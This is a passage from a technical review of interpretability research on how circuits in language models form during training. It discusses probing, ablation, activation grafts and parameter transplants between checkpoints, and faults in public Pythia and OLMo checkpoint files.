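Arora and colleagues looked for a direction at fixed places in the network, whereas Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, searched for the circuit again at every checkpoint. They continued training four already trained models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5) on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, city, university, major and employer. The models could not have known these facts beforehand, but they already had general mechanisms for recalling facts.

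Patching every connection at every checkpoint would take too long, so Ou and colleagues estimated the effect of each patch from gradients. They kept the highest-scoring connections (8,000 in GPT-2 small), enough for the circuit alone to reach over 70 per cent of the whole model's performance.

Ou and colleagues measured how concentrated the circuit was by calculating the entropy of the connections' scores. For four connections, entropy falls from 1.39 when each has a quarter of the total importance to 0.94 when one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. During training, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the change at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. They call the period before this change formation and the period after it optimisation.

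The fall in entropy alone is weak evidence that a circuit was forming. While a model can recall hardly any of the facts, it has little performance to attribute to any connection, so the scores may be mostly noise spread over thousands of connections.

Ou and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on GPT-2 small. They took the lists of connections found at the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it and at the end, and tested each list at every checkpoint with that checkpoint's weights. They counted how often the right answer was among the circuit's top ten predictions. During formation, none of the circuits improved, including the one with the final list of connections. During optimisation they all improved, and the two later lists ended up 54 per cent better on average than the two earlier ones.

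So the right connections were not enough until their weights had developed. The result also counts against masking by components outside the circuit, because the test measures what the circuit can do alone, and a mature circuit that was only being masked should have done well at once. But the score has a floor, and the right answer could climb from 5,000th place to 11th without changing it, so the circuit may have been growing steadily throughout formation.

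The number of attention heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt did rise during that period, from almost zero, mainly in the middle and later layers. Ou and colleagues infer that the models first developed a way of extracting facts, and that the lower layers then improved the information available to extract. The evidence for two phases is strongest in the GPT-2 models, because a turning point as early as epoch 1 leaves very little of the earlier phase to examine.

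### An old part joined by new ones

In all these cases, parts of a mechanism matured at different times. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that the parts of a circuit for labelling sentences matured much further apart in time. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after sentences about food and "bar" after film reviews, and end with an unlabelled sentence. The model has to work out that sentence's class and supply the matching label.

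They first worked out the circuit in three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It has three main kinds of attention head:

- Duplicate-token heads, in the early layers, detect when a label has occurred before.
- Writer heads, in the middle layers, take the class of each sentence and add it to the residual stream at that sentence's label.
- Reader heads, in the upper layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy them.

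The duplicate-token heads also help control the readers. If no label repeats, the readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and the model tends not to give a label.

Gao and Gao tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and five of the 7-billion-parameter version to see how the circuit developed. They used 30 prompts in which two labels appeared twice each and 30 matching prompts in which four labels appeared once each. The margin was the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

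At its first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the 1B model barely preferred the correct label on prompts with repeated labels, with a margin of +0.11. When Gao and Gao mean-ablated sixteen duplicate-token heads, the margin fell to −1.96, making the correct label about eight times less likely relative to the other one. They report comparisons with ablations of random heads for the finished models but not for these checkpoints, so some of the drop could be general damage to a partly trained network.

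The other abilities came later, or not at all.

| Ability | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Withholding a label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Retrieving a label by class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion tokens |

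The 1B model gave a label on 60 to 73 per cent of the prompts without repeats at the first three checkpoints, but on 3 to 17 per cent at the last three. Its margin on these prompts was negative throughout training, so it never learned to choose by class. The 7B model's margin on the same prompts had reached +0.86 by 630 billion tokens, with 67 per cent accuracy.

The parts of this circuit therefore formed at different times. The duplicate-token heads were working long before the 7B model could do the task, which it could do only once the parts that match sentences by class had formed. Someone who ablated only the duplicate-token heads, before and after the model learned the task, might find a large effect both times and wrongly conclude that a complete circuit had been masked, when the earlier circuit was incomplete, like the invented network that had step A but not step B.

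Existing heads can also take on a new function during training. In the fully trained 1B model, ablating the duplicate-token heads raised the share of no-repeat prompts that received a label from 17 to 73 per cent, about the level before withholding appeared. These heads had helped the model copy labels earlier in training, and now they also helped it withhold them. In the 7B model, ablation raised the share early in training but lowered it at the end. Finding that a head matters at two checkpoints therefore does not show that it has the same function at both.

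The evidence for the new parts is less direct than the evidence for the old one. Gao and Gao ablated the duplicate-token heads at each checkpoint but inferred from the model's answers that the readers had appeared. Neither model shows the full sequence, because the 1B model never learned to retrieve by class and the 7B model could already copy and withhold at its first checkpoint. Each measurement used 30 prompts, so the 1B model's lowest figure, 3 per cent, represents a single prompt.

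A separate experiment supports the idea that withholding is an addition to the circuit. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a synthetic version of the task, which learned to retrieve labels without developing the gate. They then trained more networks on data where retrieving a label helped only when some label had repeated. Four of the five networks learned this version, and all four developed a gate alongside the same retrieval parts. The training data can determine whether the gate appears, even when the rest of the mechanism is much the same.

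### Readable information and usable information

Using a probe to find when a network first contains the relevant information takes less work than ablating heads at every checkpoint. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether probing also shows when an intervention will work. It used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training, with four kinds of task.

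For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe to predict a target variable from the residual stream. Xun then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to the stream, and measured the change in the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. Xun compared this change with the change from adding random vectors of the same length.

From step 1,000 onward, the probes in every model could rank a pair of examples, one from each class, correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering had no more effect than a random push. Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it becomes causally effective, and that this gap remains in larger models.

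Neither probing nor steering shows whether the mechanism works, as the results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model illustrate. At step 1,000 the probe could read the variable, but the model's own answer scores ranked examples correctly only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. By the end of training the scores ranked examples correctly 97 per cent of the time, so the model must have been using the information somehow, yet steering still had no detectable effect.

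For example, suppose two numbers in the residual stream, x and y, both carry the variable, but the later layers read only x. If y is the cleaner signal, the probe will rely on it and score almost perfectly. Steering will then push y and change nothing, even though ablating x would destroy the ability. Now suppose the later layers cannot read x either, because that part of the circuit has not formed. The probe and the steering test would give the same results as before, so they cannot distinguish a working mechanism from an unfinished one.

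The probes' early success may not reflect anything the models had learned. Prompts that differ in the target variable also differ in their words, and the residual stream begins as an encoding of those words. Probing the untrained network would show how much a probe could decode before training, but Xun's earliest checkpoint is step 1,000.

The size of the push also matters. Arora and colleagues swapped in a value from a real sentence, and Gao and Gao scaled their pushes to the natural difference between two prompts. Xun's standard push had a length of 1 everywhere. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the stream's typical component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so the same push was about 26 times the typical value at first and less than half of it at the end. Xun found no response at other strengths either, so a weak push is unlikely to be the whole explanation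 for the lack of response.

Arora and colleagues found that their probe directions had a clear effect on the finished Pythia-1B, but Xun found no effect there. The two studies used different tasks, and Arora and colleagues intervened at the most effective position in each layer. Whether a direction that a probe can read also changes the output evidently depends on where and how the experimenter intervenes.

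Steering had an effect that passed Xun's threshold in the remaining five combinations, although about two of the 48 would be expected to pass by chance. The only positive effect was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it was gone by step 16,000. It deserves little weight because no effect of the standard push anywhere exceeded 0.016 logits, while random pushes in the largest model typically moved the score by 0.033. The four negative effects are more interesting because they all occurred at steps 1,000 and 2,000, where all twelve measurements were negative, including those too small to pass the threshold. Early in training, pushing towards the right answer seems to have made it slightly less likely, for reasons that are still unclear.

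Xun chose the simplest possible intervention so that the results would be comparable across models. The experiment is a good way to test whether probe directions can steer a model, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a mechanism exists. A better test for circuits would remove the information or swap it between prompts at several positions, and compare the effect with how well the model does the task at that checkpoint.

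### The top answer and the distribution behind it

The choice of output measure can cause a similar disagreement. *Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training, and reinforcement learning. On arithmetic and two sets of mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of 32 samples was correct levelled off during pretraining, while accuracy on the first try remained much lower.

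This gap is less mysterious than it sounds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

1 − (1 − p)³²

If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of 32 independent samples is correct is 48 per cent when p is 2 per cent, and 97 per cent when p is 10 per cent. As p rises from 10 to 50 per cent, first-try accuracy increases fivefold, but the 32-sample score can barely rise. A large gain in first-try accuracy can therefore come from a higher probability of answers the model could already produce.

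However, a model can get a high 32-sample score without a mature circuit. A model that guesses a single digit at random has a 97 per cent chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. Luck is a less plausible explanation on problems with longer answers, but the model may still have only a weak or unreliable version of the circuit.

To find out what closes the gap, the experimenters used activation patching with two measures, one based on the model's top answer and one on its whole output distribution. The measures agreed for most components, but some attention heads did a lot to restore the top answer while barely affecting the distribution. The paper calls these ghost heads.

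When two answers are nearly tied, patching a head can change the model's top answer while barely changing the probabilities. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 30 per cent and the leading wrong answer has 31 per cent. If patching a head swaps these probabilities, the top answer becomes correct. Accuracy would recover completely if measured by the top answer, but would rise by only one percentage point if measured by a single sampled answer. Under the first measure, the head would look more important than it was, like a component that happens to push accuracy over a threshold.

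Ghost heads were most prominent when the training objective changed and faded within each phase, so a checkpoint taken just after a change is a risky choice for the "after" side of a comparison. During mid-training, patching effects became concentrated in a few heads that mattered on both measures, which is better evidence that the circuit itself had changed.

Reinforcement learning then improved first-try accuracy without affecting the 32-sample score, and the ghost heads did not return. The paper attributes the improvement to a diffuse shift across the model. These results support the view that reinforcement learning made existing answers more reliable, but they don't fit the simplest version of masking, in which one identifiable component suppresses another. If the change is spread across the model, there may be no small set of heads to ablate or transplant.

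The way an experimenter corrupts the input can also change which heads seem to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", where the model has to complete the second date with a later year. Swapping tokens in the input and adding random noise to it identified mostly different heads. An apparent change in the important heads between checkpoints is therefore meaningful only if the corruption method and the output measure stay the same.

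### Gaps and faults in public checkpoints

Even a well-designed intervention depends on having the right checkpoint. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one at every thousandth step up to step 143,000. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. The checkpoints are therefore close together in the first few hundred steps, but there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, and they are a thousand steps apart over the next few thousand steps, when many language abilities develop.

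Small Pythia models go through a period in training when they prefer the wrong name in Mary-and-John sentences. To study this period more closely, the user teys7007 retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch and saved it every 50 steps through the transition (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*). The low point came at step 2,850, between two of the standard checkpoints. Because retraining produces a different network, the exact step may not apply to the original run.

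Conclusions about order are also less secure when they come from a single run. Several Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters have public checkpoints from nine additional random seeds, so researchers can test whether a sequence of changes recurs. Pythia-1B, the model in which Arora and colleagues found their stages, has no such set.

Other series have larger gaps. In *Why is there no intermediate checkpoint between 500B-1300B?*, siqi-zz asked about missing checkpoints for the 1-billion-parameter model from the original OLMo series, both across a stretch of 800 billion tokens and at the beginning of training. The reply was that the developers had lost a range of data. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, yumpus listed missing weight files at several steps of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, including steps 5,000 and 6,000, and at step 116,000 of Pythia-1B.

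A checkpoint file with the wrong contents is harder to notice than a missing one, because it may load without any error. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the weights now labelled as step 116,000 of Pythia-1B seem to come from a different training run. The checkpoints on either side are very similar to each other, but this one does not fit between them. An experimenter who ablated a circuit at all three checkpoints would see the result change and then change back.

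The faults in Pythia-2.8B are more extensive. The model has a standard version and a "deduped" version, which was trained on data with duplicated text removed. Li's audit, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (2026), compares five generations of published files. In the current files for the standard version, two formats contain the same weights at every checkpoint, which closely resemble the final weights of the deduped version. A third format contains copies of the deduped version's checkpoints.

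If the files for every step contained the same weights, a mature circuit would appear to exist from the beginning of training. An experimenter who took the model's early performance from published scores could mistake this for masking. Testing the downloaded checkpoints on the task would expose the error, because the model would already perform well at step 1,000. If the files were copies of the deduped checkpoints, the experimenter would be studying a different model from the one named on the label. This error would be harder to detect, because abilities and circuits develop normally across those checkpoints.

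Xun discovered the problem with the 2.8B files by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every checkpoint and requiring all the hashes in a series to differ. This takes little effort and catches repeated files. It would not catch the fault in Pythia-1B, where the wrong weights differ from all the others, so it is also worth checking that each checkpoint's weights are close to those of its neighbours.

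## Moving mature parts into an earlier checkpoint

An experimenter with sound checkpoints from before and after a transition can move components from one to the other as well as remove them. Ablation can show when a network depends on a component, but not whether that component's development was enough to change the behaviour. Putting the mature component into the early network tests this directly.

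### Grafts and transplants

A component's output depends on its weights and inputs, and training changes both. When an early and a late checkpoint process the same prompt, the component's weights from either checkpoint can be paired with its inputs from either checkpoint, giving four combinations.

| | Inputs from the early network | Inputs from the late network |
|---|---|---|
| Early weights | The early network as it was | Graft of the component's inputs |
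| Late weights | Parameter transplant | Activation graft |

An activation graft tests whether a component's mature output is enough to change the earlier checkpoint's behaviour, while a parameter transplant tests whether the component's learned parameters are enough.

The difference between a transplant and a graft matters most when a component depends on other components. Suppose an early network has no head that records the preceding token. If the experimenter transplants a mature induction head and gives the network "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head can't locate "sat", because nothing marks it as the token that followed "cat". A graft of the same head's output can still raise the logit of "sat", because that output was computed in the late network, which had both heads. A successful graft therefore shows only that the rest of the early network can use the mature output, while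 a successful transplant also shows that the early network supplies usable inputs.

Grafting the component's mature inputs into the earlier checkpoint tests for the opposite case. If the early component works properly with those inputs, it had already developed, but the parts of the model that supply them had not.

### A period of preferring the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin used both methods to study the early period in which Pythia models give the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one in Mary-and-John sentences. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. For Pythia-160M, the floor is step 2,000, where the model gave the correct name the higher logit on only 32 per cent of prompts and the average logit difference was −0.753.

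The model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.96 at step 3,000, so the model was not getting worse in general. The dip also appeared in nine other runs of the same model, with a different random seed, data order or set of starting weights, all of which fell below 50 per cent. But the dip concerns only how the model ranked the two names. At the dip's lowest point, the model's top prediction was neither name on almost 99 per cent of prompts.

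Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the residual stream at one position at a time to find where in the sentence the harmful information was. They did this both at the floor and at the end of training. The table gives the change in logit difference.

| Position overwritten | Replacement | Floor | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | From a sentence with another name there | +0.95 | −4.12 |
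| Second mention of the repeated name | Random numbers | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First mention of the repeated name | Random numbers | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| The name that appears once | Random numbers | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The token after the first mention | Random numbers | −0.82 | −4.45 |

Overwriting the activations at the second mention helps the early model and harms the finished one, and no other position shows this reversal. As in the finished model, replacing the original activations with random numbers has almost the same effect as replacing them with activations from another sentence, so the effect comes from losing the originals. This shows where in the sentence the change occurs, but the patch can't identify the components responsible because it overwrites everything at that position.

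Some of the harm comes from 21 of the model's 144 attention heads. Dahiya and Blondin chose these heads on separate prompts, and neutralising them produced the rise of 0.804 mentioned earlier. To check whether the choice of heads mattered, they tested 200 sets of other heads from the same layers, matched for where they attended and how strongly they wrote. On the prompts for this comparison, the chosen heads had an effect of +1.092 and none of the matched sets exceeded +0.056. The result was much less clear in the retrained 160M model, where the best matched set came within 0.003 of the chosen one.

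The heads copy names. When the experimenters replaced only the information that these heads read at the first "John" with that of another name, the logit for "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit for the other name rose by 2.26.

Later in training, a different head does the most to correct the error. Dahiya and Blondin mean-ablated each head at the end of training and selected the one whose ablation hurt performance most. Ablating it reduces the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, although the right name still has the higher logit on 78 per cent of prompts. This head attends from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and lowers the score for that name.

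At the floor, the same head placed 0.0088 of its attention on the second mention. This rose to 0.849 by step 3,000 and 0.934 by the end of training. Its output took longer to develop. The part that directly opposed the repeated name measured 0.03 at the floor, 1.34 at step 3,000 and 6.22 at the end.

### Giving the early model a mature head

These measurements show that the suppressing head developed around the time of the recovery, but not that it contributed to the recovery. Dahiya and Blondin therefore copied the head's mature query, key, value and output weights, along with its own biases, into the floor checkpoint. They left the rest of the early model unchanged and tested the patched model without further training.

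| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| With the mature suppressing head | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| At the end of training | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy, before and after the transplant | 32%, 69% | 29%, 89% | 36%, 81% |
| Share closed by eight unrelated heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

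Transplanting a single mature head reverses the average preference in all three models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed much less of the gap, so mature weights don't have this effect in general. That control excluded the suppressing head and the 20 heads that most strongly promote the right name, so it doesn't show that only the suppressing head could help.

The early head also differed from the mature one in more than strength. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied the early head's output by 16 in the 160M model, the logit difference rose only from −0.753 to −0.535. The head still had to learn where to attend and what to write.

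Grafting the mature suppressing head's output into the floor checkpoint raised the logit difference by 0.583 in the 160M model and by 0.752 in the 410M model. As a control, grafting in another mature head's output of similar size raised it by 0.013 in the 160M model and lowered it by 0.351 in the 410M model. The control makes it unlikely that just any large mature output would have had the same effect.

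The grafts had less effect than the transplants, which raised the logit difference by 1.60 and 2.58 in the same two models. This is surprising because a graft supplies the finished output, while a transplanted head has to compute its output from immature inputs. The mature output suits the state of the mature network, however, and the transplanted head can respond to the early network's state, including its stronger preference for "John", which may make its output more useful there. Dahiya and Blondin treat the two experiments as separate tests that support the same conclusion, and don't explain why the effects differ in size.

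### Which account fits

The suppressing head fits new construction best, because at the floor it barely attended to the right place, had almost no direct effect on the repeated name, and didn't help when amplified. The official checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the head could have developed smoothly between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Its output also kept growing long after the recovery began, so its later development can fairly be called gradual.

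Masking explains less of the low point, because neutralising the copying heads recovered so little and there was no mature suppressing head for them to mask. The low point came because the copying heads were already active before the suppressing head that would correct them had formed.

But the early network already had some of what the correction needed. The transplanted head could use the early network's inputs, just as step B could use the existing step A in the invented network. In the finished 160M model, the head depends partly on information about repetition from the first feed-forward layer. Replacing that layer's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name cuts the head's attention to the second mention from 0.93 to 0.68. None of this effect travels directly from the layer to the head, so other components must pass the information on. At the floor, those components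 or others like them evidently worked well enough for a partial rescue. Measuring where the transplanted head attends in the early network would show how well they worked.

The rescue was incomplete, so other parts that formed later may also contribute. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin also added the mature weights of the eight heads that most strongly promote the right name, and the share of the gap closed rose from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent. The copying heads were still in place throughout, so they may account for some of the remaining gap. Repeating the transplant with those heads neutralised as before would test this.

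These percentages aren't shares of responsibility, because if the heads interact, the apparent contribution of each depends on the order in which the experimenter adds them. The suppressing head's effect also depends on the network around it. In the 410M model, transplanting it into the early checkpoint gains 2.58, but ablating it at the end of training loses 1.76. Other components in the mature model may make up for part of the loss, or the early model may have more to suppress.

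The size of the gap also depends on the choice of endpoint. Dahiya and Blondin measured it to step 143,000, but the recovery had begun by step 3,000 in the 160M model, when the preference was much weaker than it eventually became. The 35 per cent figure therefore understates how well the single head explains the model's return to above 50 per cent. But the head's weights also came from step 143,000, so they include everything it learned after the recovery. Transplanting the head from step 3,000 would better test whether it caused the recovery.

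The measure compares only the two names, so a head that lowers the score for "John" can reverse the preference without making "Mary" a likely answer. At the floor, the model usually ranked many other words above both names. The rescue therefore applies only to the model's choice between the two names, not to its ability to complete the sentence.

It is still unclear why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. The answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one if the first and last matched. These exceptions made up between 2 and 10 per cent of the examples. All ten networks fell below chance on the exceptions before improving, and in nine of them the effect of replacing the repeated symbol changed from helpful to harmful. A common copying rule with a rare exception can therefore produce the same pattern, but this doesn't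 establish that it did so in Pythia.

### Grafts from fine-tuned models

The same methods work between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which the prompt places seven objects in lettered boxes and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains. Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B from other researchers and the team's own FLoat-7B, were each right 82 per cent of the time.

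Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads find the position of the correct object in the prompt, and "value fetcher" heads then use that position to attend to the object and copy its name. With every other head mean-ablated, the circuit matched the full model's accuracy. The same 72 heads reached 73 per cent accuracy in the fine-tuned model Goat-7B and 72 per cent in another, FLoat-7B, while random sets of heads scored about 1 per cent. When the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

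To find which heads accounted for the improvement, the researchers ran the same prompts through Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model, then patched the fine-tuned model's head outputs into Llama-7B one group at a time. Patching the value fetcher heads raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably.

The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect any improvement in the heads before them. Patching these outputs into Llama-7B shows that the model can use them, but not that the fetchers' own weights improved. Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the shared heads and the additional ones contributed. Transplanting the fetchers' weights instead of their outputs would show how well those weights work with Llama-7B's original position information.

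The tests of the circuit in each model are stronger evidence for their main conclusion, that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. Such strengthening is closer to gradual growth than to new construction or masking, although the additional heads mean that part of the mechanism may be new. Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well before fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to an ability that appears from nothing.

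In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared grafts and transplants directly, using base and instruction-tuned Llama models. One task was to follow an instruction to write in capital letters. They identified a direction in the residual stream associated with following the instruction, then measured how far each graft or transplant moved the base model's internal state towards it.

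The two methods ranked largely different components highest, with grafting selecting mostly attention heads in the middle layers and transplanting selecting mostly neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads from grafting severely damaged the tuned model, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little. Restoring the top neurons from transplanting recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons contain much of what instruction tuning added, and that the heads gather and pass on the resulting signal.

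Their method may understate what the heads learned, because they transplanted only each head's query and output weights. They left the key and value weights in place because several heads can share them in these models. For neurons, they transplanted all the input and output weights. Even so, the comparison shows why a strong effect from transplanting a component is poor evidence that the component itself changed during training.

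### Importing attention patterns during training

An experimenter can also import part of a mature network and then continue training, which combines a graft with clamping. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues did this in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using an eight-layer transformer that learned facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. The network first learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn facts about particular people.

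Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints from one run, then trained a new network from the same initial weights. Throughout the new run, they replaced the network's attention patterns with those that one of the saved checkpoints produced on the same text. The rest of the network learned as usual. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally made the network learn faster than patterns from earlier in it.

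This suggests gradual growth, since the attention patterns were improving while the loss stayed flat. But at steps 500 and 1,000, the patterns were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model was attending less to the person's name and more to words that indicate the type of fact, which helps it guess common answers but not learn who lives where.

The experiment shows that mature attention makes facts easier to learn. It doesn't show that patching the same patterns into a single early checkpoint would have let the network recall any facts, because its other layers had not yet stored them. A test without further training could therefore have failed even though poor attention was delaying learning.

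### Swaps between separately trained networks

So far, the donor and the recipient have come from the same run or shared a starting point. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, swapped properties between separately trained networks that grok modular addition or multiplication. A network's weights form one long list of numbers, θ, which can be written as

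θ = r × u

Here r is the norm, or overall size, of the weights, and u is their direction, the weights divided by r so that the norm becomes 1. For example, the weights (3, 4) have a norm of 5 and a direction of (0.6, 0.8).

Truong took checkpoints of two networks before they grokked, combined the norm of one with the direction of the other, and continued training. To identify the circuit that formed, Truong compared the mix of frequencies in the combined network's embedding with those in the two original networks after they finished training. Each task had ten pairs of networks, and each pair allowed two combinations. In all 40 cases, the final circuit more closely resembled that of the network that supplied the direction.

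A random direction at the same angle from the recipient's own did not produce this preference, so the result depends on what the donor had learned, not just on how far the weights moved. The conclusion also held when Truong transferred the optimiser's record of recent gradients from either network.

It is not very surprising that the direction of the weights carries the circuit's identity, since it contains everything about the network's many thousands of weights except their overall scale. Swapping directions is close to transplanting the whole network and rescaling it, so all the partner components move together. The more informative result is that networks which had not yet generalised were already on course for a particular mix of frequencies. This fits the earlier evidence that the final circuit starts to take shape during the plateau, although the starting weights could also have set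 that course before any useful circuit existed.

The norm had a weaker effect. Giving a network another network's norm moved its grokking delay only about 30 per cent of the way towards the other network's delay, and the effect disappeared when Truong swapped the norm of only one group of layers. The norm didn't affect which circuit formed.

The recipient's norm did predict how easily a donor could change the circuit. Truong moved the recipient's direction towards the donor's in small steps, keeping the norm fixed, and trained a network from each point. The final circuit switched from the recipient's to the donor's over a narrow range. In the addition networks, recipients with large norms switched 24 to 30 per cent of the way along, while those with small norms switched at 64 to 89 per cent. Weights shrink as these networks approach generalisation, so the circuit seems harder to change when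 a network is close to grokking. The pairs fell into two groups with widely separated norms, so the exact relationship between norm and switching point is unknown.

These swaps test something different from the Pythia transplants because the network is trained further after the swap. That training can correct a poor match between the parts or develop an imported part into something else, so the result shows what the imported weights lead to after training rather than what they can do immediately.

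### When a transplant fails

A transplanted component may have no effect even if the hypothesis about it is correct. The early network may lack another component that the transplanted one needs, or the two networks may store the same information in different ways.

In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case of a missing partner. They trained a 12-layer transformer, the donor, on 100 million words of English and identified an induction circuit made up of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the first layer, which feeds them. They then copied different parts of the circuit into new networks with random weights, trained each network on 30 million more words, and measured how much of the fully trained donor's advantage over an ordinary new network it had. They also did the reverse, resetting the same parts of the donor to random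 values before the additional training.

| Parts moved or reset | Advantage gained when moved | Advantage left after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The six heads recover most of the advantage, but only with the first layer, so they look rather unimportant from the first row alone. The first layer's feed-forward part writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this constant to attend by position. In the donor, zeroing that part's output reduced one previous-token head's attention to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average kept the constant and fully restored the head's attention.

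The random heads serve as a control. Together with the first layer, they recovered 37 per cent of the advantage, so trained weights helped somewhat even without the circuit. The circuit heads recovered much more, which supports the hypothesis about what they do.

Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand, without copying any of the donor's weights, and it gave a new network the donor's full advantage. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the circuit's function rather than from other information in the trained weights. But all these networks had 30 million words to adapt to, so the percentages describe a head start in training rather than an immediate rescue.

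A missing partner should be easy to detect when the experimenter has a good idea of which component it is. Transplanting the component and its partner together should work, and so should grafting the component's output, if the later layers can use that output. Grafting the missing input alongside the transplant should also help, if it is available from the late checkpoint.

Mismatched coordinates are harder to diagnose. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the early network encodes a repeated name along the direction (1, 0). A mature head that reads along (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the signal, and one that reads along (0, 1) receives nothing, even though the information is there. Separately trained networks are especially likely to differ in this way, which is why, in the image-labelling experiments of Singh and colleagues, an imported first layer helped much more when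 both networks started from the same random weights.

The experimenter can test for a mismatch between checkpoints by moving a control component that does the same job at both. If that control stops working after the move, the candidate component's failure is weak evidence against it. Transplants from successive checkpoints can show whether the effect weakens as the donor and recipient grow further apart in training. Moving a larger block that contains both the component that writes a signal and the one that reads it should avoid much of the mismatch.

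For grafts, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful control. The experimenters moved internal states between a model's checkpoints at two stages of post-training, while the model added numbers. Some states came from a problem with the opposite carry, and others came from the same problem. They calculated

carry effect = margin with opposite-carry states − margin with same-problem states

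The margin is the log probability of the digit that the opposite carry would produce, minus that of the correct digit. States from the same problem contain the right carry, so any damage they cause must come from moving them between checkpoints. Subtracting their effect leaves the effect of changing the carry. The comparison gave no sign that the two checkpoints represented the carry differently, but it included only 15 pairs of problems.

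A null result is also more informative when a similar graft works elsewhere in the same pair of models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 as they processed textbook summaries. The base model's average score was −0.12 and the fine-tuned model's was −0.50. States from the positions of the text did not transfer this difference at any of 12 layers, in either direction. States from the positions after the text did transfer it, and at layer 14 they moved the base model's score to −0.59 and the fine-tuned model's to −0.02.

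The null result is therefore unlikely to come from a general incompatibility between the two models. More likely, they represent the text in much the same way but use those representations differently. States at some positions might still transfer better than states at others, so the successful exchange is not a perfect control for the unsuccessful one.

Attention patterns avoid part of the coordinate problem because they show how attention is divided among positions in the prompt, which are the same in both networks. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swaps these patterns between post-training checkpoints that respond differently to biasing cues in a prompt. To rule out errors in the patching code that could look like a scientific result, the experimenters also gave a checkpoint its own patterns back and confirmed that its logits did not change.

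Swapping patterns in the middle layers of the Tulu model transferred most of the difference, with scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions. Ten sets of layers outside the proposed circuit scored between −0.29 and +0.14. However, two random sets scored 0.63 and 0.74, which broke the specificity rule the experimenters had set in advance. Both sets included a layer later found to belong to the mechanism, so the experimenters tested that layer separately in a second round. They had discovered its role using the same prompts, so the revised account is less secure than if it had passed a test on new ones.

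A failed transplant counts against the hypothesis if the components that the transplanted component depends on are present and the coordinates match. The experimenter can then put the early version of the component into the mature network. If the network performs just as well, and no backup component is compensating, the change that produced the ability probably happened elsewhere.

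## When the circuit's components change during training

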